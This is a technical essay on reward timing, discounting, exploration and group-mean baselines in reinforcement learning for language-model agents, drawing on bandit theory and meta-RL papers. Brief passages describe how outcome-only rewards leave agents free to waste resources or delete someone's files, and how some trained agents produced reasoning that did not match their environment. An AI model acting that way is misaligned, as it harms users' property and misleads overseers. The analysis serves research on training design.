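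The agent with γ = 0.999 failed rather than succeeding slowly, and a failure earns no success reward at any discount factor. Binary search always finishes within six guesses, so it is also an optimal strategy for the undiscounted objective under a ten-turn limit. The lower discount factor therefore seems to have made a good strategy easier to learn, as well as rewarding speed more. The game also gives rewards at individual turns, so it isn't a pure test of a single final reward.

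Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the relation between discounting and length for a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. For γ close to 1, the discounted return is approximately

J ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps in a successful rollout. The first-order effect of the discount is thus a small charge for each step of a success.

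They proved that if a policy stays optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, it has the highest possible success probability and, among policies that tie on success, the shortest successful rollouts. A weak enough discount therefore only breaks ties, but how weak it must be depends on the task. In the example above, the more successful policy has the higher discounted return for any γ above 0.995. If that policy succeeded 81 per cent of the time instead of 84, the threshold would rise to almost 0.999.

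Ayoub and colleagues then trained four open models on mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without a discount on the reward for correctness. With the discount, Qwen2.5-7B's average response on GSM8K, a set of school problems, shrank from 218 to 170 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. On the harder MATH set, its average response shrank from 491 to 385 tokens and its accuracy went from 64.8 to 64.6 per cent. For each model and dataset, they reported the discounted setting with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. The results therefore show that a harmless discount existed, but not that every value near 1 would have been harmless.

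Their discounts were also very weak. In one series of runs on GSM8K, γ was between 0.0000001 and 0.0000005 below 1. Even at the strongest of these settings, 500 extra tokens reduce the reward by only 0.00025, so under this objective, saving them would justify losing less than 0.03 percentage points of accuracy (own calculation). Yet answers became shorter, and Ayoub and colleagues report that stronger discounting could reduce accuracy. Division by the group's standard deviation probably explains this. When all rollouts in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the tiny length penalty, and the division can magnify those differences to the size of ordinary advantages. The pressure towards short answers is then much stronger than the value of γ suggests.

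Penalizing length can also backfire. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write programs for graphics processors, reports that after 10 training steps with an explicit length penalty, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning and its reward collapsed. Ayoub and colleagues guarded against such a collapse by penalizing large departures from a recent copy of the model. They also exempted the final answer from the discount, because models trained without that exemption sometimes dropped required formatting or even zeros from long numbers.

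A discount and a fixed penalty per step treat failed rollouts differently, although Ayoub and colleagues call the two equivalent in this setting. A failed rollout earns 0 whether it lasts 5 steps or 500, so a discount doesn't penalize the time it wastes. The maze agent of Duan and colleagues lost 0.04 for every step, whether or not it found the target. Unlike a discount, such a penalty gives an agent that can stop at any time a reason to abandon tasks it rarely solves.

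### Delays and costs that the final check misses

Without a discount, a patch that passes on turn 20 earns the same reward as one that passes on turn 290. Other events during the rollout don't affect the reward either, unless they change the result of the final check. The agent might rerun an hour-long test suite twenty times, send hundreds of requests to a paid service, or delete someone's files and restore them from a backup. If the checker only tests the repaired program, rollouts with these actions get the same reward as a rollout without them. The objective neither encourages nor discourages such behaviour, so whether the trained agent does these things depends on its earlier training and on which habits happened to accompany success.

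The final reward can include penalties for the agent's behavior during the rollout. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes such a reward for agents that research questions using text and images. It subtracts a penalty for repeated searches even when the answer is correct, but penalizes idling, looping or hitting a limit only in failed rollouts. Making several tool calls in one round sets the whole reward to zero. The agent still receives one number at the end, but that number depends on the transcript as well as the answer. Wasteful behavior that the designers did not anticipate still goes unpenalized.

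### Turn limits and token budgets as horizons

An undiscounted objective still has a horizon, because every rollout has a limit on turns, tokens or time. A rollout gets full credit if it succeeds within the limit and none if it needed even one more turn. A limit of 15 turns reverses the ranking of the two policies above even with γ = 1, because the slower policy never finishes.

A turn limit works differently from a discount when the agent has turns to spare. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 10 steps instead of 20 always raises the return of a success. Under a limit of 100 turns, finishing sooner makes no difference unless the agent can't predict how long a task will take and needs the spare turns as a safety margin. Liu and colleagues point out that people training with GRPO have adjusted the turn limit to get efficient agents, which a discount could have produced more directly.

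*LiteResearcher* (2026) reports that the share of its research agent's rollouts cut short by the context window fell from about 28 per cent to about 2 per cent over 420 training steps. The average number of turns fell from roughly 30 to 24, while the average reward rose from 0.42 to 0.70. The developers attribute the shorter rollouts to the agent no longer getting stuck in loops of useless actions. The limit gave the agent a reason to avoid those loops, although a generally more capable agent would probably also have repeated itself less.

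Hardware costs often determine the limit on rollout length, because every additional turn lengthens all the rollouts in a group. The horizon of the training objective can therefore be an engineering compromise rather than a judgement about how much the future matters.

### How common the arrangement is

Liu and colleagues name several 2025 systems, including Search-R1, ReTool and SimpleTIR, that store the whole interaction as one sequence and give it one reward, which in effect sets γ to 1. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the total reward of rollouts of up to five turns, and set γ to 1 even with PPO, where a discount would have been easy to apply. *AREX* (2026), on another research agent, says that group-relative methods normally give each rollout one reward and all its tokens the same advantage, then adds small bonuses for key steps.

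These descriptions agree with one another and span both years, but they are not a count, and Liu and colleagues were promoting an alternative. The evidence is better for research systems than for commercial products, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the rewards and discounts they use to train agents. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5 has published the model's reward components, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the public material as too thin to reproduce the training. According to the paper, the developer added rewards for running subtasks in parallel and for finishing them, then reduced both to zero during training so that only the reward for the task outcome remained.

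Some teams do discount the final reward. *IterResearch* (2025) uses γ = 0.995 per step for a research agent, so the third step earns 0.99 if the agent reaches the right answer in 5 steps and 0.918 if it takes 20. *PORTool* (2025) compares four values of a similar decay factor and settles on 0.95, which gave the best final reward and the fewest tool calls. With a factor of 1, the agent tended to make more calls, even when its final reward was competitive. With a factor of 0, it learned slowly because its earlier steps got no credit for the outcome. LaMer also discounts, but between attempts in trials with several episodes.

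### Outcome-only training on long tasks

*Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) tests CANOPY, a training recipe that rewards only the final outcome. Many researchers have doubted that a single reward at the end is enough to train small models on long tasks, and have added intermediate rewards or human-made examples. The paper argues that the difficulty has a different cause.

The first problem it identifies is a shortage of informative comparisons. If every sibling fails, all rewards equal the group mean and the task contributes nothing to the outcome part of the update. For a task with success probability p and n siblings, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

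1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with a success probability of p = 0.05, the chance that at least one sibling rollout succeeds is 34 per cent with 8 siblings and 81 per cent with 32. CANOPY therefore uses 32 siblings and keeps the hardest tasks, which earlier teams had dropped as harmful.

The second problem is that repeated training on a small set of tasks gradually makes the model's rollouts nearly all alike. CANOPY uses each batch of rollouts for a single update and adds a light penalty for moving away from the original model. It also weights all of the model's tokens equally, so that tokens in long rollouts don't count for less.

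The main experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications in which an agent writes and runs Python code to complete tasks a user might set. Hidden tests check the final state of the applications, and the reward was 1 if all of them passed and 0 otherwise. The CANOPY team trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks for 90 steps, using 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 hours of GPU time. Each rollout could last up to 50 turns.

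The trained model completed 86.9 per cent of the standard test tasks and 67.6 per cent of a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. The original model averaged 32.4 and 19.7 per cent with the same turn limit. The trained model topped the public leaderboard when the team submitted it in February 2026. The next-best result the team lists for a trained model is 75.2 per cent on the standard set, although models and testing procedures differ between entries.

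The team also retrained the model, changing one thing at a time. These scores are averages over four attempts at the standard test tasks, with the 50-turn limit.

| Training variant | Tasks completed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7 |
| Each rollout's tokens averaged separately | 74.1 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5 |
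| 8 siblings instead of 32 | 63.1 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 |

Partial credit for passing some of the tests did not help. The team trained each variant only once, so it calls the small difference of 1.8 points suggestive. Partial credit still arrived at the end of the rollout, so the comparison does not test discounting or rewards for individual steps. The team also did not try partial credit with 8 siblings, where its own argument implies partial credit should help most.

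The 16-point gap may not be due entirely to group size, because the run with 8 siblings had the same number of training steps and so only a quarter as many rollouts. The team calls a comparison with equal compute the most important check still to be done on its central claim. The simulator's reliability also mattered. Similar runs had stalled near 47 per cent before the team fixed its servers, and reached 73 to 74 per cent afterwards.

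After training, CANOPY also raised the limit from 50 turns to 100 and allowed more tokens. The average score rose from 79.5 to 83.2 per cent on the standard tasks and from 54.6 to 66.1 per cent on the harder ones. A model can thus use more turns than its training objective covered, although part of the gain may come from the less random sampling also used in these tests.

In a second experiment, on repairing real software, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from solving 31.3 per cent of problems to 47.9 per cent, with a limit of 80 turns. Rollouts that crashed or produced no usable patch received a reward of −0.2, so the reward was not purely 1 or 0.

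Both experiments used tasks with a reliable automatic check and rollouts of tens of turns, far fewer than the 300 or more that Yang and colleagues describe. CANOPY limits its claim to tasks of this kind and excludes open-ended research and controlling web browsers.

Wang and colleagues found in *RAGEN* that agents rewarded only for success produced reasoning that did not match the state of the environment, or stopped reasoning and simply acted. Their main experiments used models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. CANOPY's scores do not establish this, because they measure completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task with wrong reasoning.

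## Exploration when every step pays and when only the result pays

In the maze task of Duan and colleagues, the agent loses a little reward for every step into a dead end and every step back out. A bug-fixing agent rewarded only for the result loses nothing by opening the wrong file, provided it still fixes the bug before its turns run out. This difference comes from the timing of the rewards, which determines whether exploration itself reduces the total reward. It doesn't depend on a discount factor.

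### Cumulative regret and simple regret

Suppose a bandit has several arms, and the best one pays μ* on average. An agent makes n pulls and then recommends one arm. *Cumulative regret* is the reward the agent lost over all n pulls by not pulling the best arm every time:

Rₙ = Σₜ (μ* − average payout of the arm pulled at step t)

*Simple regret* is the reward lost by the final choice alone:

rₙ = μ* − average payout of the recommended arm

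If one arm gives a reward of 0.8 and another gives 0.5, an agent that pulls each of them 50 times and then recommends the better one has a cumulative regret of 15 and a simple regret of 0.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate cumulative and simple regret with a drug trial and a face cream test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so every wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas before selling one cares only about the quality of the one it sells, so it should minimize simple regret.

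Classic meta-RL resembles the drug trial. Duan and colleagues describe maximizing the reward of a whole trial as "equivalent to minimizing the cumulative pseudo-regret". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines pseudo-regret by comparing the agent with the arm that has the highest average reward, rather than with the arm that happened to yield the most in a particular run. It equals the average of Rₙ over many runs. The two goals are equivalent because the best arm's total doesn't depend on the agent, so earning more reward reduces regret by the same amount. Strictly, RL² minimizes a discounted version, in which early losses count more than late ones.

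As in the face cream example, the objective with a terminal outcome reward includes only the final result, though the earlier steps still give the agent information. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes pure exploration similarly, with the agent using its samples only to identify the best action rather than treating them as rewards. The comparison is imperfect because pulling a bandit's arms doesn't change them, whereas a coding agent explores and works in the same files, so a bad experiment can spoil the final result.

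Cumulative regret can also reward an agent for avoiding unfamiliar situations. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a thought experiment about a learner that has to choose well in many different situations. If the learner could also pick the situation it faces in each round, it could keep its cumulative regret low by picking the same one every time and learning a good action for it, but it would learn nothing about the others. This strategy doesn't work under simple regret, which is measured after an exploration phase.

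### The lower bound of Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz

Low cumulative regret leads to a good final recommendation to some extent, because an agent with low cumulative regret pulls good arms most of the time. If the agent recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of pulls, n.

However, Bubeck and colleagues proved that very low cumulative regret limits how good the recommendation can become. Consider bandits whose arms pay either 1 or 0. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that on every such bandit its average cumulative regret stays below some constant times ε(n), where ε(n) describes how fast regret may grow with the number of pulls. Then for any set of arms that meets the conditions below,

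average simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. A smaller ε(n) makes the right-hand side larger. The bound holds however the agent chooses its recommendation.

For UCB, the standard hand-designed strategy, ε(n) is the logarithm of n, the slowest growth possible. The bound is then proportional to n^(−D), so doubling the number of pulls divides it by a fixed factor. If an agent instead pulls every arm equally often, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, but Bubeck and colleagues showed that its simple regret shrinks exponentially. In the long run, equal exploration therefore gives better recommendations than UCB.

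The proof relies on an unlucky run of rewards from the best arm. Suppose this arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 but has given 0 on every pull so far. An algorithm with low cumulative regret has to stop pulling such an arm quickly, because on another bandit the arm really would be worthless. The probability that the best arm gives only zeros is about 1 in 10,000 after 10 pulls and practically zero after 100 (own calculation). An algorithm that stops early therefore keeps a small but real risk of rejecting the best arm, and no method of choosing the recommendation can remove that risk.

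The theorem has several conditions:

- There must be at least three arms, with payout probabilities that are all different and none equal to 1.
- The bound holds for some ordering of the arms, not for every ordering. An agent that always pulls the first arm has no regret of either kind when that arm happens to be the best.
- The guarantee on cumulative regret must cover every bandit with 0-or-1 payouts.

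The last condition makes the theorem hard to apply to meta-RL. Training an RL² agent improves its average score over one distribution of tasks but doesn't guarantee how it will perform on bandits outside that distribution. A weak version of the theorem still applies, with ε(n) = n, because cumulative regret can never exceed n.

The theorem shows that the two objectives eventually call for different amounts of exploration, but not that they do so within one rollout. Bubeck and colleagues found that when the number of rounds n was small or moderate, some strategies designed for low cumulative regret gave better recommendations than strategies whose simple regret shrinks exponentially. A rollout of a few dozen turns may well fall in that range.

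### A safe arm and an unknown arm

A smaller example shows the difference in a short trial. (All results in this example are own calculations. The example falls outside the theorem, because it has only two arms and one of them may pay 1 every time.)

A safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. With probability q, an unknown arm gives 1 on every pull; otherwise it always gives 0, so a single pull shows which kind it is. The agent knows q, which is less than one half, and has to decide whether to test the unknown arm.

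First suppose that N pulls remain and all of them count equally. A successful test gains 0.5 on each of the N pulls, because the agent stays with the new arm. A failed test loses 0.5 once, because the agent then goes back to the safe arm. Testing is worthwhile if q · N/2 exceeds (1 − q)/2, which gives

q > 1/(N + 1)

With 10 pulls, the unknown arm needs a 9.1 per cent chance of being good. With 100 pulls, 1 per cent is enough.

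In an endless trial with a discount factor γ, a success gains 0.5/(1 − γ) and a failure still loses 0.5. The condition becomes

q > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

This is the same threshold as before, with N equal to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). An agent with γ = 0.99 in an endless trial has the same threshold for testing as an undiscounted agent with 100 pulls left.

Now suppose that only the last pull counts and that there are at least two pulls. If the agent tests first, its last pull earns 1 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.5 + 0.5q. If it doesn't test, it earns 0.5. Testing is therefore worthwhile for any q above zero.

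A test can also do lasting damage. Suppose it ruins the whole attempt with probability h, whether or not the unknown arm is good, and a ruined attempt earns nothing. When only the last pull counts, the agent should test if (1 − h)(0.5 + 0.5q) exceeds 0.5, which gives

q > h/(1 − h)

If h is 5 per cent, the unknown arm needs a 5.3 per cent chance of being good to be worth testing. The agent should never test it if h is 50 per cent or more.

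| Pulls that count | Risk of ruin | Lowest worthwhile q, 10 pulls | Lowest worthwhile q, 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without a discount | None | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Only the last | None | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
| All, without a discount | 5% | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| Only the last | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

A terminal reward penalizes fatal mistakes but not recoverable ones. In long trials, a reward at every step penalizes fatal mistakes nearly as much, since the thresholds in the last two rows approach each other as the number of pulls grows. For a coding agent, reading an irrelevant file or trying a patch and undoing it is a recoverable mistake. Overwriting the only copy of a file that the checker needs or using up the turn limit is fatal.

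### Free exploration episodes in meta-RL

Some meta-RL researchers have also trained agents for the final result only. Beck and colleagues put both kinds of objective into one formula:

J(θ) = E[ G(episode K) + … + G(last episode) ]

G is the discounted return of one episode. Episodes are numbered from 0, and K, the *shot*, is the first episode whose return counts. With K = 0, every episode counts, as in RL² apart from small differences in discounting. With K = 1, the first episode doesn't count, so the agent can use it to explore. The simplest form of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning uses K = 1 and two episodes, the first to collect data for a weight update and the second to score the updated policy. Beck and colleagues note that an agent can take more risks while its returns don't count, though training effort is wasted when those risks go wrong.

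*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduces E-RL², a version of RL² in which exploratory actions get credit only for rewards in later episodes. The agent still observes all its rewards during the exploration episodes, because it needs them to learn about the task, but the trainer replaces those rewards with zeros when it calculates returns for the weight update. The discount factor remains in the formula, so E-RL² changes when rewards count but still discounts them.

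The test environment, Krazy World, is a grid with eight types of square. Some give a reward, some kill the agent and some need a key. The colours and the effects of the controls can change from task to task, so the agent has to learn them again. E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods tested, although its results varied most early in training. The RL² agents tended to find one goal square, keep returning to it and stop exploring.

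The scoring somewhat favoured E-RL². Stadie and colleagues gave both agents three exploration episodes and scored them on the fourth and fifth, while RL² had trained for reward in every episode. But RL²'s behaviour looks poor even for an agent trained to maximize reward across all episodes. Reaching a goal doesn't end an episode in Krazy World, and one grid can have several goals, so an agent that had found more of them could have collected more reward in every later episode. Poor learning seems at least as likely to explain RL²'s behaviour as the difference between the two agents' objectives.

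### Learning to explore before learning to use the findings

An agent may not learn to explore even when exploring doesn't reduce its reward. What it discovers raises the final reward only if it already knows how to use the information, which it doesn't early in training.

The two-arm example shows how reliably an agent must act on a test's result before testing helps (own calculation). Suppose that after a test the agent picks the better arm with probability s on each later pull, and the worse arm otherwise. Each of those pulls earns (q + s)/2 on average, while an agent that always pulls the safe arm earns 0.5 per pull. Testing improves the final pull only if s is greater than 1 − q. If the unknown arm is good one time in ten, the agent has to act correctly on the result more than 90 per cent of the time. Until it does, training discourages testing, even if only the last pull counts.

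Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore and learning to use what exploration finds. Their example is a robot that has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Looking for the ingredients is only useful if the robot can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them. If it happens to search well early in training but then cooks badly, the low reward makes it less likely to search well in future.

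Their method, DREAM, also gives the agent a free exploration episode and counts only the episodes after it. It avoids the trap by training the two skills separately:

1. During training, each task has an identification number. The policy that does the task receives a compressed description derived from that number, so it can learn without any exploration.
2. The compression discards whatever the policy doesn't need. The description might keep where the ingredients are and drop the colour of the walls.
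3. A separate exploration policy earns a reward for each step that makes the description easier to predict from what the agent has seen.
4. On new tasks there is no useful identification number, so a decoder reconstructs the description from the exploration episode.

DREAM optimizes a result-only objective by giving rewards at every exploration step. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the best solution to its separate training problems is also the best solution to the original problem, if the networks are flexible enough and the exploration episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant. In a simple case, they also proved that DREAM needs far fewer samples than RL² to learn how to explore, and that the gap grows exponentially with episode length.

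In a cooking experiment comparing DREAM with E-RL², the agent had to find out which ingredient each fridge contained and then put two ingredients into a pot in the right order. DREAM came close to the best possible score. E-RL² checked the fridges only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower than DREAM's, barely above those of an agent that didn't explore. Both methods had the same objective here, so the gap came from how they learned.

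DREAM had extra information, because E-RL² never received the identification numbers. But the numbers alone weren't enough, since IMPORT also received them and did worse than E-RL² at cooking. The results average only three training runs per method, and the team designed these tasks to need separate exploration, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how often.

Meta-RL methods that update weights during a trial face the same difficulty. Their exact gradient includes terms that credit actions in early episodes for rewards in later ones. According to Beck and colleagues, practitioners often leave these terms out. Omitting them biases the gradient, because it then ignores how early actions affect what the agent learns, but including them often adds so much noise that the gradient works worse.

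Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found a similar trap under cumulative reward. One of their tasks is a larger version of the two-arm example, a bandit with 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0 across tasks, but in a given task some of them may give much more than 0.5. An agent should try the others and then stay with the best arm.

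Four of five RL² training runs learned to pull only the first arm, for a total reward of 50. The mean over all five runs was 56.1. First-Explore, the method that Norman and Clune propose, averaged 127.7, slightly more than Thompson sampling (123.3) and UCB (116.8). RL² did well when they changed the first arm's payout to 0, so it could learn to explore when that didn't mean sacrificing immediate reward. With 100 pulls left, testing the other arms was clearly worthwhile, so RL² failed to maximize total reward, the objective it was trained on. Neither a short horizon nor the choice of that objective explains the failure.

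First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploit policy learns to earn as much as possible in a single episode, given what earlier exploration found. The explore policy learns to imitate exploration episodes that were followed by an exploit episode that earned more than any before it. Its training doesn't count the rewards it earns while exploring, or compare it with an agent that skips exploration. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward over the whole trial. Rewarding exploration only for its result can therefore help train an agent for cumulative reward.

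Norman and Clune warn that this explore policy may be unsafe outside a simulation, because penalties barely affect it. A robot chef trying a new recipe could damage the kitchen or endanger people, and its training would not discourage this unless the damage made later episodes worse. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

The chicken-and-egg problem is probably less severe for language-model agents than for these small networks, which start with random weights. A pretrained model can often use an error message or the contents of a file before any reinforcement learning. CANOPY's starting model, for instance, already completed about a third of the standard AppWorld tasks. The problem could still arise with information that a model can't yet use, such as the output of an unfamiliar diagnostic tool.

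### Reward timing and discounting compared

In the two-arm example, when every step is rewarded, each test gives up some reward, and the discount factor limits how long a discovery has to make up for that loss. If only the last of a fixed number of pulls counts, testing gives up no reward. Discounting then changes nothing, as with rollouts of equal length, and the threshold stays at zero for any γ above 0.

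Discounting matters again if the agent decides when to finish. Suppose it can commit to an arm at any time and receives one reward when it does. A test delays that reward by one step, so it is worthwhile if γ(0.5 + 0.5q) exceeds 0.5, or

q > (1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 11.1 per cent for a terminal reward and 9.1 per cent when every step is rewarded. With γ = 0.99, it is about 1 per cent in both cases (own calculation). A discounted terminal reward thus discourages testing about as much as discounted rewards at every step do. Exploration carries no penalty only if the terminal reward is undiscounted or its timing is fixed.

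Without a discount, the effect of reward timing depends on the share of the trial spent exploring. Suppose there are 20 pulls and many unknown arms, each with a 6 per cent chance of being good. If every pull counts, the best strategy is to test new arms for up to five pulls and return to the safe arm if none is good, which gives a 27 per cent chance of finding a good one. If only the last pull counts, the agent should keep testing for up to 19 pulls, which raises the chance to 69 per cent. With 200 pulls, both chances are above 99 per cent (own calculation).

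The bandit scores of Duan and colleagues also show that exploration adds little in short trials when every pull counts towards the score. With 50 arms and 10 pulls, a greedy rule and the Gittins index both scored 6.5. With 500 pulls, the greedy rule scored 13 per cent less than the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues think RL² did so well in 10-episode trials on their random decision problems because it started exploiting sooner than the hand-designed methods. Ten episodes were too few to learn how such a problem worked, so more exploration would not have raised the total reward.

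Reward timing therefore distinguishes a language-model rollout from RL² as Duan and colleagues trained it, but not from meta-RL in general. An RL² trial with one episode and a single undiscounted reward at its end would have the same objective as an undiscounted language-model rollout. Conversely, LaMer counts a success in any of three attempts and gives more weight to earlier successes.

An agent can also recover from more mistakes in free exploration episodes than under a terminal reward. When an agent dies on a square in Krazy World, the environment resets, and the agent remembers the square in the next episode. It loses only the rest of that exploration episode. A language-model agent that destroys its working files usually has no reset, so its single rollout fails. Under a terminal reward, it can explore without penalty only as long as it can undo the consequences.

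## Comparing a rollout with its siblings by subtracting the group mean

Subtracting the group mean resembles grading on a curve, in that a rollout scores higher when its siblings do badly. If two of eight rollouts fix the bug, each success has an advantage of +0.75 (before any division by the group's spread), but if seven of eight fix it, each success gets only +0.125. With ordinary rewards, this doesn't train the model to make one rollout beat the others, because a rollout can't affect its siblings' rewards, and a baseline that a rollout can't affect drops out of the expected update.

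### Why the baseline drops out

Let π(y) be the probability of rollout y from a given prompt, and let b be any baseline that doesn't depend on y. The baseline's contribution to the update, averaged over all possible rollouts, is proportional to

E[b · ∇ log π(y)] = b · Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The second step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the same proof for a baseline that depends on the history before an action, such as a critic.

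A policy with a single weight shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose the weight sets the success probability through a logistic curve, and that probability is now 0.25. The slope of the log-probability is then +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average update is the same for any baseline (own calculation):

| Baseline | Contribution of successes | Contribution of failures | Average update |
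|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The group mean doesn't quite meet the condition, because it includes the rollout's own reward. The *leave-one-out* baseline, the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, does meet it. Call it bᵢ. The group's total reward is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so

rᵢ − group mean = rᵢ − (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

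In the group with two successes out of eight, a successful rollout has one success among its seven siblings. Its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857, and 7/8 of that is 0.75, as before.

Subtracting the group mean therefore gives the leave-one-out update multiplied by (G − 1)/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that the learning rate can absorb this constant. The implied objective is still expected reward. GRPO's separate step of dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective.

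The model can improve even though the advantages in each group always add up to zero. Each update shifts probability from below-average rollouts to above-average ones, and the updated model then generates the next group. Over many updates, the success rate can rise from, say, 25 to 80 per cent.

During a rollout, the model also can't compete with the sibling rollouts, because its context contains no information about them. For example, it can't take more risks when it is behind.

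### Sampled updates can still go wrong

The proof is about an average over all possible rollouts, but a real training run uses only a sample of them, and each update changes which rollouts the model produces next.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed the consequences on a bandit whose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Their policy started with only a 0.6 per cent chance of pulling the best arm (own calculation from their starting weights). They compared two baselines that make the updates equally noisy, one below and one above the baseline that minimises the noise. With the low baseline, a pull of the second-best arm more often counted as better than expected, which made the policy more likely to pull that arm again. Some of the 15 runs settled on it permanently, whereas all 15 runs with the high baseline ended at the best arm.

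They also proved that, on one such bandit, the least noisy baseline can leave training stuck on a worse arm, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with certainty. The theorem applies to the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the agent samples a rare action. Plain policy gradients showed similar tendencies in their experiments.

The expected return, which the group mean estimates for each prompt, worked well as a baseline in these runs. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) attributes the benefit mainly to less aggressive updates rather than to lower variance, since the variance of the natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without this baseline. A baseline can therefore affect which policy training reaches without changing the objective.

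### A critic's changing prediction and the group's single number

Duan et al. and Wang et al. both used recurrent critics, whose predictions could change within a trial. When the maze agent first sees the target, a good critic predicts a higher return, so the trainer can credit the step that brought the target into view. The group mean, by contrast, is the same for every token in a rollout.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs a useful diagnostic in 30 per cent of its rollouts. It then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the diagnostic, so its overall success rate is 25 per cent. In one rollout it runs the diagnostic and then writes a bad patch. Assume that the critic is perfect, that there is no discount and that the group mean happens to be 0.25. The setting λ from Generalized Advantage Estimation controls how much the critic's later prediction errors count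 towards an earlier action. The advantages of the two actions are (own calculation):

| Action in the failed rollout | Group mean | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the diagnostic | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| Writing the bad patch | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Only the critic with λ = 0 gives the diagnostic positive credit in this rollout, but subtracting the group mean gives it the same credit on average over many rollouts. A rollout with the diagnostic gets +0.75 in 60 per cent of cases and −0.25 in 40 per cent, for an average of +0.35. The critic gives that credit in a single rollout, while the group-mean method only averages out the chance in later steps over many rollouts.

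Mishra and colleagues call the group mean biased over several turns because it estimates the expected return at the prompt, not at the current turn. After the diagnostic, for example, every action gets 0.35 too much credit on average. This error biases the estimate of each action's advantage, but it depends only on what happened before the action, so by their own proof it drops out of the expected update. Rewards that the agent collected earlier in the rollout drop out for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GRPO is inherently a method for single turns.

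The extra noise can still be a serious problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, uses a scaling argument rather than a measurement to estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn rollout than in single-turn reasoning. Some newer methods, such as GiGPO, get information about individual steps from the siblings. *TRCA* (2026) describes another, GraphGPO, which merges the rollouts into a graph of states and scores each transition by its relation to successful endings.

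One advantage of a group mean over a critic is that it measures the difficulty of the particular task. Suppose two bugs have similar descriptions, but the agent fixes one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A critic that can't tell them apart predicts 0.5 for both at the start, whereas the group means will be near 0.9 and 0.1. In classic meta-RL, the critic always has this problem at the start of a trial because the task is still unknown.

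A critic is also difficult to train, since it should be accurate at every intermediate token, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes. When Liu and colleagues compared training methods on language games, PPO with a critic scored best on the long Sudoku task but did poorly on Minesweeper. They attribute both results to how well the critic had learned.

### GRPO in classical control tasks

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested GRPO on five standard control tasks with small networks trained from scratch. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCarContinuous), and controlling two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Each configuration had ten training runs of a million steps.

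The standard PPO runs used a critic and γ = 0.99. Other versions of PPO removed the critic and used either no baseline, a random number, a moving average of past returns or the mean return of the batch. GRPO used groups of eight episodes and γ = 1.

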